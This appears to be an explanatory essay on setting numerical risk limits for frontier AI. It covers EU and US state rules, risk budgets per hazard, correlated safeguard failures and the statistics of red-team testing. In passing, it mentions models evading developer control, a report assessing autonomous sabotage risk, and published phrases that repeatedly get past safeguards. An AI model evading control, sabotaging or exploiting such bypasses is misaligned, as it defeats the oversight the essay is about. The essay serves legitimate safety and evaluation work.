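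A provider can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), or find another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The safety chapter sets out the following procedure:

1. Identify the systemic risks. The list must include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
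2. Estimate the probability and severity of harm from each one.
3. Define measurable tiers of model capability for each risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
4. Add a safety margin. It should allow for tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities, for later improvements and for users who get around the safeguards.
5. Go ahead only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and explain the decision to the EU's AI Office. The explanation must include conditions under which it would no longer hold.

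The Code's procedure is demanding, but it doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The European Commission accepts estimates in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. A provider can, but doesn't have to, add a numerical risk estimate to its tiers, which would amount to a tail limit. Two providers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both follow the Code.

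Setting the tiers in advance is still useful. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies must decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before deployment. Waymo likewise sets its release targets in advance.

### California and New York

A tail limit needs a severity and a maximum probability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, supplies only the severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

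- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

"Material" suggests that a negligible chance doesn't count, but the law doesn't specify whether one in a million is negligible. Legislators negotiated over severity, and an analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that set the severity threshold at 100 deaths.

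The definition leaves out some very large losses. Suppose System B runs on an advanced model, and a faulty update makes it send 2,000 wrong payments of $1 million each in one afternoon. The $2 billion loss is large enough, but a mistaken payment isn't theft, so the definition probably wouldn't cover it unless the model had evaded control. If the 2,000 payments went wrong separately over several months, each incident would also be too small to qualify.

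The law applies to "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A model trained with fewer is exempt, even if it is more capable. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds, apply safeguards, and review both before deployment or extensive internal use. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally to the state.

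New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has almost the same definition and duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill went further by requiring safeguards "to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", the National Law Review reports, but the replacement text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January omits that duty. A newer bill, which LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) shows in committee in May 2026, would direct a state office to set minimum standards against "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", though that wording also contains no number.

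Both states require large developers to follow their own frameworks. In New York, the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A voluntary promise therefore gains legal force once a developer publishes it. This may discourage precise promises, because a prosecutor can more easily prove that a company broke a numerical limit than that its safeguards were not "appropriate".

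The two laws also face federal opposition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

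A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage.

The difference matters because risk depends on more than what the model can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon. Each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success alone and a ten-in-10,000 chance with a model's full help, but safeguards stop all but 1% of them from getting that help. The model then adds this many successful attempts per year:

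100 × 9/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.0009

A risk threshold of one extra success per 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year, would allow this deployment. If 1,000 people a year were trying, the model would add 0.009 successes a year, nine times the threshold. A capability threshold would trigger the same safeguards in both cases, because the capability is the same.

Developers mostly use capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared large AI companies' frameworks as they stood in November 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2) assigned stricter security and deployment standards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) distinguished "High" from "Critical" capability, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) defined "critical capability levels".

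These rules are more like aviation's development assurance for software than its limit of one in a billion, because a capability threshold determines when a developer should strengthen its safeguards but doesn't show how much risk will remain.

The frameworks also differ from the law on what counts as severe harm. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework defined it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's thresholds are 50 people and $1 billion. A developer that relied only on a definition like OpenAI's could therefore miss risks that the state considers catastrophic.

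Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold can be a reason for caution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out from its tests that the model had reached the threshold for weapons assistance, so it acted on that worst case and applied its stricter safeguards.

### Why Koessler and colleagues would use both

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds right in principle because they address harm, which is what society cares about. A capability threshold can be too strict if nobody is able or willing to misuse the capability, and too loose if many people are. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a developer compare them. Without a common unit, the developer might unknowingly tolerate a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

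The main obstacle is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is divided. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers and society's weak points. Researchers can test a model's capabilities with much less uncertainty than they can estimate its risk.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first set a risk threshold, then model how particular abilities could lead to harm and use the results to help choose capability thresholds and matching safeguards. They recommend that the company then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to deploy.

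In the weapons example, the company would work backwards from its limit of 0.001 extra successes a year. If 100 people try each year and 1% get past the safeguards, one person a year gets the model's help. To stay within the limit, that help must raise the person's chance of success by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The company would then look for a test score that corresponds to that much help, and require stronger safeguards for models that score higher.

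The risk estimate could also inform the deployment decision directly, but it is too uncertain to be the only basis for approving or blocking a model. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or carry out further tests.

### How a developer words its conclusion

A developer can assess a severe risk without calculating its probability, as Anthropic did in its pilot report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025. The report examined whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic supported this conclusion with arguments about the model's aims, its abilities and the safeguards around it.

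Readers can criticize the reasoning, which is an advantage over a bare assurance. But they can't compare "very low" with a limit, or tell whether another company's "low" means more risk or less. The phrase also doesn't specify how much use it covers. System B's failure rate per request sounds very low too, but it is far too high for a platform that handles a billion requests a day.

Developers publish many other numbers in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, including test scores and the share of attacks that get past safeguards. These numbers could help estimate risk, but Touzet and colleagues object that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at such measurements of capability and don't work out how likely or how large the resulting harm would be.

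### What has changed since 2024

Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that regulators had yet to use capability thresholds. The EU's Code now requires them for the main systemic risks, and California requires large developers to publish their thresholds.

Methods for estimating risk have also improved. A 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues of unsolved problems in managing the risks of advanced AI describes one method that researchers have applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers divide an attack into steps and estimate how it would go without AI. They then use test scores to estimate how much AI helps at each step, and combine the results into an overall figure. Because each assumption is visible, a critic can dispute one number instead of the whole conclusion. The final figure is still hard to check, because there are few comparable incidents and the most serious harms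 may never have happened.

Company practice has changed less. The review found that developers still rely on capability thresholds and often leave out the safety margin that the Code requires. For some developers, reaching a threshold means stopping development or withholding the model, while for others it means adding particular safeguards. Their frameworks also tend to assess each risk separately without explaining how to judge the total, although the Code requires developers to judge both.

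Many developers now assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline. This makes sense if people could cause much of the harm without the model. But Ziosi and colleagues found that companies choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline moves with every release, total risk can grow even though each increase looks small. Ten releases that each add 10% to the risk of the previous one would multiply the original risk by about 2.6.

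### The dispute over numerical limits

Supporters of numerical limits want to prevent companies from deciding what risk is acceptable after seeing the results. A public number would also let outsiders compare developers and argue about the level of risk itself. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the number, because the public bears much of the harm. Companies already decide what risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, even if they never state a number.

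One objection is that a numerical estimate can give false precision. In the weapons example, the estimate of 0.0009 depends on the number of people trying, the help they get from the model and the share who evade the safeguards. If each of these could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about one extra success in a million years to almost one a year. An approver who saw only 0.0009 would think the model had narrowly passed. A verbal rating such as "low" wouldn't remove that uncertainty, but reporting the full range would show the approver that the estimate can't establish whether the model passes.

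Missing data is a more serious problem, and its extent varies with the hazard. A company can count mistaken refunds, but nobody has a record of AI systems escaping human control from which to calculate a rate. Other harms are hard to count, and Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and human rights violations as examples. The FAA chose not to assign failure rates to software design errors, which is some reason for restraint in assigning them to AI hazards.

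A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the same example, a developer could bring a failing model under the limit by assuming fewer attackers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors. Different assessors could also estimate separate steps of an attack, which would make it harder for any of them to aim for a particular total. These measures would help, but companies can game verbal descriptions of risk at least as easily as numbers, and outsiders would find the descriptions harder to prove wrong.

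Even with perfect risk estimates, people would disagree about the acceptable limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Regulators can't simply copy an established figure, and AI's benefits are hard to compare with those of a chemical plant or a tunnel.

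Touzet and colleagues propose a division of labour that would address some of these problems. Developers would model how their systems could cause harm and estimate the probabilities, and independent experts would audit the work. Before certifying a system for deployment, regulators would compare the results with risk limits set in advance, so developers would no longer choose the limits they must meet. Auditors could test the developers' assumptions but could not supply the missing data.

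## Setting a risk budget for each hazard

The EU's Code and the American state laws leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Once a developer has chosen a figure, such as one catastrophe in 10,000 years, engineers can work out how reliable each safeguard must be by dividing the total among hazards and converting each share into a failure rate.

The example in this section is an imaginary assistant that answers 100 million requests a day. All its input figures are illustrative.

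### Defining the deployment and listing hazards

The approver first defines the deployment by its model version, tools, safeguards, permitted users and expected usage. The assistant handles 36.5 billion requests a year. The unit of exposure should match the hazard. For deliberate misuse, the natural unit is an attempt, so someone who rephrases a refused request 50 times has made 50 attempts.

Aircraft engineers list hazards function by function, and the FAA also expects them to examine combinations of failures, because several minor ones can be catastrophic together. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends that AI developers start from published lists of known risks and add open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers outside the known categories. In one of its examples, a model that can read very long documents may help someone build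 a weapon by using papers that the user supplies, even if its training taught it nothing dangerous.

Severity depends on the worst plausible outcome. The FAA has engineers consider circumstances that would make a failure worse, such as bad weather, but combine them only if they could be expected to occur together. Dangerous help from the assistant is a catastrophic hazard because its worst plausible outcome is mass death, even though most people who obtained that help would fail to hurt anyone. The approver accounts for the small chance of mass death later, as a probability, and would count it twice by also using it to lower the severity class.

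### The total and the reserve

Each severity class needs its own total risk budget. For the assistant, the approver caps the frequency of catastrophes from all causes at 10^-4 a year, or one in 10,000 years. The approver reserves half of that, 5 × 10^-5 a year, for hazards missing from the list.

The history of the Space Shuttle suggests that reserving half of the total may be too little. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett used a risk model built after both fatal Shuttle accidents to work out how dangerous earlier flights had been. They then removed what engineers had learned from the accidents, to estimate what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time. Just before the Challenger accident in 1986, the actual risk was about five times the predicted figure. By the 87th flight, it was still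 about three times the predicted figure. A factor of five would justify reserving four-fifths of the total, which would leave each of ten listed hazards with 2 × 10^-6 a year.

These factors come from a model of one programme, but rockets show a similar pattern across 19 launch systems, where about 28% of the first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7% of all launches. An approver could therefore hold a larger reserve at first and release some of it as experience accumulates.

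Engineers knew that cold could make the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets fail and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both risks, and each destroyed a Shuttle. The reserve therefore also has to cover listed hazards that turn out to be worse than expected. Changes to a system can use up the reserve too. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, more debris struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. An update to an AI model could have a similar effect, so the developer should recalculate the budget after each update.

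### Dividing the rest

If the total is divided equally, each of the assistant's ten listed hazards gets 5 × 10^-6 a year. British aviation regulators divided their total equally when they arrived at one in a billion. Equal division requires no information about costs, but it depends on how the developer draws up the list. Splitting "weapons" into biological, chemical and nuclear weapons would give weapons three shares instead of one and leave less for the other hazards.

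Equal shares can also rule out a system whose total risk is low. Until 2016, the FAA limited expected public casualties from expendable rockets to 30 per million launches for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and distant blast waves. A rocket with 40 from debris and none from the other hazards would have failed, while one with 30 from each would have passed, despite a total of 90. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 per million for the three hazards combined. The US Air Force had already made a similar change after more than 5,000 launches.

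For expendable rockets, the FAA kept a separate limit for each hazard, which could pose a risk of at most one in a million per launch to any one person. It also gave launch and re-entry separate budgets, because a single budget would make the re-entry calculation depend on the chance of a failed launch. ACTA, a company that commented on the proposal, pointed out that neither budget covered a spacecraft that failed in orbit and later fell uncontrolled. The FAA agreed and said the law did not let it regulate that case. An AI developer with separate budgets for releasing a model and for later giving it new tools should check for similar gaps.

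Cost-based division gives larger shares to hazards that are expensive to control. Suppose cutting the risk tenfold costs $1 million for each of nine hazards and $11 million for the tenth. The developer would meet the total most cheaply by making the shares proportional to those costs. The nine would get 2.5 × 10^-6 a year each, and the tenth would get 2.75 × 10^-5. Compared with equal shares, the developer would spend about $2.7 million more on the nine and $8.1 million less on the tenth, for the same total risk.

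The method reduces costs, but the people exposed to the tenth hazard would face 5.5 times as much risk as under equal division. A limit on the risk to any one person, like the FAA's, would reduce this problem. The method also rewards a team for exaggerating its costs, and an outside check of the cost estimates would reduce that incentive.

*CENTRY* divides risk by component instead of by hazard, with separate budgets for data, hardware and the model. Suppose the budgets are 3, 3 and 4 units and the actual risks are 1, 1 and 7. The total of 9 is within the overall budget of 10, but the model has exceeded its own. The framework then requires corrective action, so unused budget for data cannot offset the model's excess risk. However, because *CENTRY* measures risk as expected harm, a developer could offset a higher chance of catastrophe by reducing frequent, minor harms within the same component.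 The framework also has to infer each component's risk from the system's behaviour, which may not show whether the data or the model caused the risk.

### From a yearly budget to a limit per attempt

One of the assistant's ten hazards is helping someone who is seriously trying to cause mass harm. One request in a million is an attempt to get such help, which makes 100 attempts a day, or 36,500 a year. A safeguard screens each attempt. If the safeguard fails, the probability of a catastrophe is only 10^-7, because the attacker still needs skill, materials and luck.

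| Quantity | Value | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 million a day | Illustrative input |
| Cap on catastrophes | 10^-4 a year | Illustrative input |
| Reserve | Half, or 5 × 10^-5 a year | Illustrative input |
| Budget for each of ten hazards | 5 × 10^-6 a year | 5 × 10^-5 ÷ 10 |
| Serious misuse attempts | 36,500 a year | Illustrative input of one per million requests |
| Limit on catastrophes per attempt | 1.4 × 10^-10 | 5 × 10^-6 ÷ 36,500 |
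| Chance of catastrophe if the safeguard fails | 10^-7 | Illustrative input |
| Permitted safeguard failures | 1.4 × 10^-3 of attempts | 1.4 × 10^-10 ÷ 10^-7 |

The budget therefore allows the safeguard to fail in about one attempt in 730, or 50 times a year. Developers can test for that rate far more easily than for a catastrophe rate of one in seven billion attempts. But the limit depends on the 10^-7 figure, which no test of the assistant can establish. If the true figure is 10^-6, the budget allows only one failure in 7,300 attempts.

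Campos and colleagues describe the same relationship in general terms. Once a developer has set the tolerated risk and measured how dangerous the model's abilities are, it can calculate how well the safeguards must perform. It can also start from the tolerated risk and the existing safeguards, and calculate how dangerous the model's abilities can be. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer may have to limit the model's abilities instead.

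### If the safeguard has already failed

The budget assumes that the safeguard is working and misses an occasional attempt. It could also stop working altogether, for example after an update disconnects it from the assistant. Aviation's rule on latent failures requires engineers to consider the risk that remains once a hidden failure is present. For the assistant, that risk is:

36,500 × 10^-7 = 3.65 × 10^-3 a year

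This is 730 times the hazard's budget and about 36 times the cap on catastrophes from all causes. If the same safeguard protects against all ten hazards and the other nine are similar in size, the total rises to about 3.7% a year.

A complete failure lasting 12 hours would use up the hazard's budget for the whole year, even if the safeguard stopped every attempt the rest of the year. So would one failure a month that went unnoticed for an hour. The operator therefore needs an alarm as well as a reliable safeguard. If a system failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the FAA requires the combination of that failure and a failed warning to be extremely improbable. The assistant's operator could test the safeguard with known misuse requests every few minutes and stop the assistant from answering risky questions whenever one gets through.

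An approver could also directly limit the risk that remains when one safeguard is down, for example to 10^-4 a year for this hazard. The assistant then needs a second safeguard that lets through no more than about 2.7% of attempts, because 2.7% of 3.65 × 10^-3 is 10^-4. If two safeguards each let through 2.7% and fail independently, both will miss about one attempt in 1,300. The yearly risk would then be 2.7 × 10^-6, about half the budget.

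### Copies of one model and repeatable attacks

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if nothing makes both safeguards fail together. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance *q*~cc~ that a common cause defeats both barriers from their remaining independent failure rates, *q*~1~ and *q*~2~. The chance that both fail is then:

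*q*~cc~ + (1 − *q*~cc~) × *q*~1~ × *q*~2~

If one attempt in every 100 uses a trick that defeats both of the assistant's safeguards, the combined failure rate rises from about 0.08% to 1.1%. That puts the hazard at nearly eight times its budget, and improving either safeguard against other attacks would barely help. To stay within the budget, such tricks can succeed in no more than about one attempt in 1,600.

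The error from assuming that safeguards fail independently grows with the number of safeguards. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), several safety techniques each fail one time in ten, and multiplying their failure rates gives a one-in-ten-billion chance that all fail together, which implies ten techniques. If all ten shared the same weakness, the chance would still be one in ten.

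Experiments show that AI systems share weaknesses. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment using AI coding agents instead of human programmers. In the original, the programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. The 2026 study used various models and three programming languages, and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

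Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three deciding by majority vote failed on 131. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the groups would have averaged less than one failure, so a developer who multiplied the failure rates would have underestimated the groups' failures more than a hundredfold.

Copies of one model share more errors than different models do. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

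*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a similar effect in forecasting. Its calculation is consistent with a standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth:

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For ten copies of the same model, *ρ* was 0.68, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy.

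None of these experiments tested safeguards against misuse, so they do not give a value of *q*~cc~ for the assistant. But they give an approver good reason to reject a calculation that assumes *q*~cc~ is zero, especially if one copy of a model checks another. Using different models helps somewhat, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models built from the same components tend to make similar errors. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that detect different signs of danger or use different technology. For the assistant, one safeguard could examine the text of a request, and another could use ordinary software to limit which tools new accounts can use.

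The multiplication is also unreliable when attacks can be repeated. If every attempt had an independent one-in-730 chance of getting past the safeguard, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once. But a phrase that works once will often work again, on any copy of the assistant and for anyone who learns it. Suppose someone publishes such a phrase and it appears in 1% of the year's attempts. About 365 attempts would get through, seven times the 50 that the budget allows.

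Publication would probably attract more attackers as well. The number of attempts and the failure rate would then rise together, but the budget treats them as fixed and unrelated. If every attacker adopted the phrase, the operator would have at most 12 hours to block it before using up the year's budget, the same as if the safeguard had stopped working. The risk calculation should therefore include how quickly the operator can respond.

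### Adding all failures into one score

Some proposals give a deployment a single budget for failures of every severity. In Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, a critical failure counts as 3 points, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The permitted score per 1,000 requests depends on the use:

| Use | Points allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Critical decisions, such as credit or medical triage | 1 |
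| Customer service | 5 |
| Internal work, such as document search | 20 |
| Experiments | 100 |

The proposal has practical strengths. A company must choose the category before choosing a model, and it can hold the same model to a stricter standard in medicine than in document search.

The weights, however, let a system offset one critical failure by preventing six low-severity ones. A credit system that handles 100,000 requests a month is allowed 100 points, so it could make 33 critical errors and stay within its budget. If the imaginary assistant counted as customer service, it could have more than 166,000 critical failures a day. Raising the weight for critical failures would reduce these numbers but would still allow offsetting. A separate limit for each severity class would prevent it, because a system could not then offset a death by preventing typing errors.

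Bajaj's example shows that a combined score can easily mislead. A credit system has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests, which gives it 5 points. Bajaj's table puts its budget use at 50%, which should trigger a warning, but the proposal's formula gives 5%, which counts as healthy.

The score also includes only observed failures. Bajaj reviewed 36 publicly documented incidents and classified 53% as silent, meaning that monitoring and evaluation had both missed them. A low score could therefore mean that the system works well or that its operator is not detecting failures.

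### Where the total could come from

Ziosi and colleagues say that defining acceptable risk for advanced AI in a way that is tied to harm remains an open problem. An approver could borrow the yearly total from another industry, but that industry's limit may use a different unit of exposure. Campos and colleagues calculate that aviation's limit of one event per billion flight hours means one event every 114,155 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. For 1,000 aircraft flying continuously, it means one every 114 years. An AI assistant that serves millions of people at once is more like the fleet than the single aircraft.

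Borrowed figures also depend on the size of the accident. If each catastrophe killed 1,000 people, the assistant's cap of 10^-4 a year would be 100 times looser than the most permissive limit in the survey of other industries that Koessler and colleagues cite.

Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the figure through a democratic process. Until that happens, they want each developer to publish its own figure, consult the public and justify any large departure from the levels used in other industries. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer could describe a scenario and limit its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The 10% is only there to illustrate the format, since few people would accept such a high risk.

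Developers have been slow to put a number on the risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider a score of 3% for how well it defined its risk tolerance. The provider had promised to keep risk at an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, which the review considered vague. The review recommends stating a maximum probability and severity for each type of risk.

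Bajaj would leave the choice to a company's legal, compliance, product and machine-learning teams. These teams know the product but do not represent the people it could harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry should not decide alone, partly because a loss that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one. It cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

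Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. If 20 companies each adopted the assistant's cap of 10^-4 a year, together they could cause one catastrophe every 500 years on average. A regulator could also set a total for all of them and divide it among them, which no single company has the authority to do.

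## What a test run without failures shows

The imaginary assistant keeps its misuse hazard within budget if its safeguard fails in at most one of every 730 attempts, a rate of about 1.4 × 10^-3. Its developer can check this by running test attempts against the safeguard and counting how many get through. If none do, the approver needs to know which failure rates that result makes implausible.

### The upper bound after a clean run

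If the safeguard fails with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others, it stops all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the upper bound at 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

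Unless *n* is small, this is very close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

To show that the assistant's safeguard fails no more than once in 730 attempts, the developer needs about 2,200 trials without a failure, which is feasible. The budget also limits catastrophes to 1.4 × 10^-10 per attempt. Showing this directly would take about 22 billion trials without a catastrophe, or 600,000 years of misuse attempts at the assistant's rate of 36,500 a year.

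The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this safeguard is good enough. If 100 developers each submitted a safeguard that failed slightly more often than the limit, about five of the safeguards would still complete 2,200 attempts without a failure. To reduce that to one in 100, an approver needs about 3,400 attempts without a failure.

### How far a clean run should shift the odds

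An upper bound does not depend on what the approver believed before the test. Kaur (2026) calculates how far a run without failures should change that belief in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The calculation described here applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Red-team campaigns need separate treatment because each probe depends on earlier ones.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model produces harmful output at an unsafe rate *p*. Under the other, it does so at half that rate, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean run under the unsafe hypothesis divided by its probability under the safe one:

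[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Suppose the approver starts with even odds and the model passes 520 prompts. If the unsafe rate is one in 100, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to about 7%. If the unsafe rate is one in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

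The table gives the number of clean prompts needed to divide the odds by a chosen factor. Kaur's figures, in the three middle columns, follow exactly from the formula. The last column replaces the safe hypothesis with a failure rate close to zero.

| Unsafe rate | Divide odds by 2 | Divide odds by 10 | Divide odds by 100 | Divide odds by 100, safe rate near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 459 |
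| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 460,515 |

When the safe rate is near zero, the ratio becomes (1 − *p*)^*n* and the approver needs about half as many prompts. The rule of three uses the same comparison. After 2,200 clean attempts, the odds that the safeguard is bad fall by a factor of 20 if the alternative is a nearly perfect safeguard, but by a factor of only about 4.5 if the alternative is one that fails half as often as the bad one.

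The approver also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Let *L* be the cost of approving an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and let *O* be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Approving has the lower expected cost when the likelihood ratio is at most:

1/(*L* × *O*)

If a wrong approval is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, the ratio must be 0.01 or less. At an unsafe rate of one in 1,000, meeting that threshold takes 9,204 prompts without a failure. If the approver has good reason to think the prior odds are ten to one in the model's favour, the threshold rises to 0.1 and 4,602 prompts are enough.

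This rule is useful because it makes the approver state both numbers. But a loss ratio of 100 is hard to reconcile with a comparison between *p* and *p*/2. Suppose harm is proportional to the failure rate, and the unsafe model does $100 of harm and the safe one $50. For a wrong approval to cost about 100 times as much as a wrong refusal, the model's benefits must be worth about $50.50. Approving the unsafe model then loses $49.50, while refusing the safe one forgoes only 50 cents, so even the safe model would barely be worth deploying. Large loss ratios make more sense when the safe rate is near zero, so an approver who uses one should probably use the last column.

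Kaur is fairly favourable about benchmarks for common harms. Seven of the eight public test sets in the paper have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% at a failure rate of one in 100. The benchmarks are too small for rarer harms. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a model would pass a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure 59% of the time, and would pass even the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, 12% of the time. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a test without failures can't even halve the odds when the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000.

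A single failure can also be weaker evidence of an unsafe model than people expect. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of one in 100, we would expect about five failures from the unsafe model and two or three from the safe one, so seeing only one is evidence that the model is the safe one. That conclusion is about the average rate, but a failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which may matter more if an attacker can use the same prompt.

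### What weakens a clean run

All these numbers assume independent trials, but benchmark writers often generate many prompts from one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so ten versions provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, allows each family its own failure rate and gives a bound of about 0.8% for the same inputs. If the prompts in each family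 always passed or failed together, there would be only 52 independent trials and the bound would be 5.6%.

A similar problem arises when testers sample several answers to each prompt. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, covered 328 prompts with five answers each and counted four prompts as failures. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that fail. It doesn't give the share of harmful answers, which is what users experience, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers failed.

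Test inputs may also differ from real ones. Kaur compared prompts from two well-known benchmarks to 9,089 questions from real users, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. Most of those users weren't attackers, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

Even a small gap in coverage can outweigh a long clean run. Suppose the assistant's developer tests only in English, and 1% of real misuse attempts are in a language where the safeguard might not work at all. After 2,200 clean English attempts, the overall failure rate could still be as high as:

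0.99 × 0.14% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

This is eight times the limit, and more tests in English would hardly reduce it. The developer has to test the other language or block requests in it.

If the person or program grading the answers notices only 60% of harmful ones, a clean run limits the rate of *noticed* failures, and the developer must divide that bound by 0.6 to limit the rate of all failures. The assistant's safeguard would then need about 3,600 clean attempts instead of 2,200. Developers can measure the share of harmful answers a grader notices by giving it answers already known to be harmful. But extra trials do not help if the grader misses a whole type of harm.

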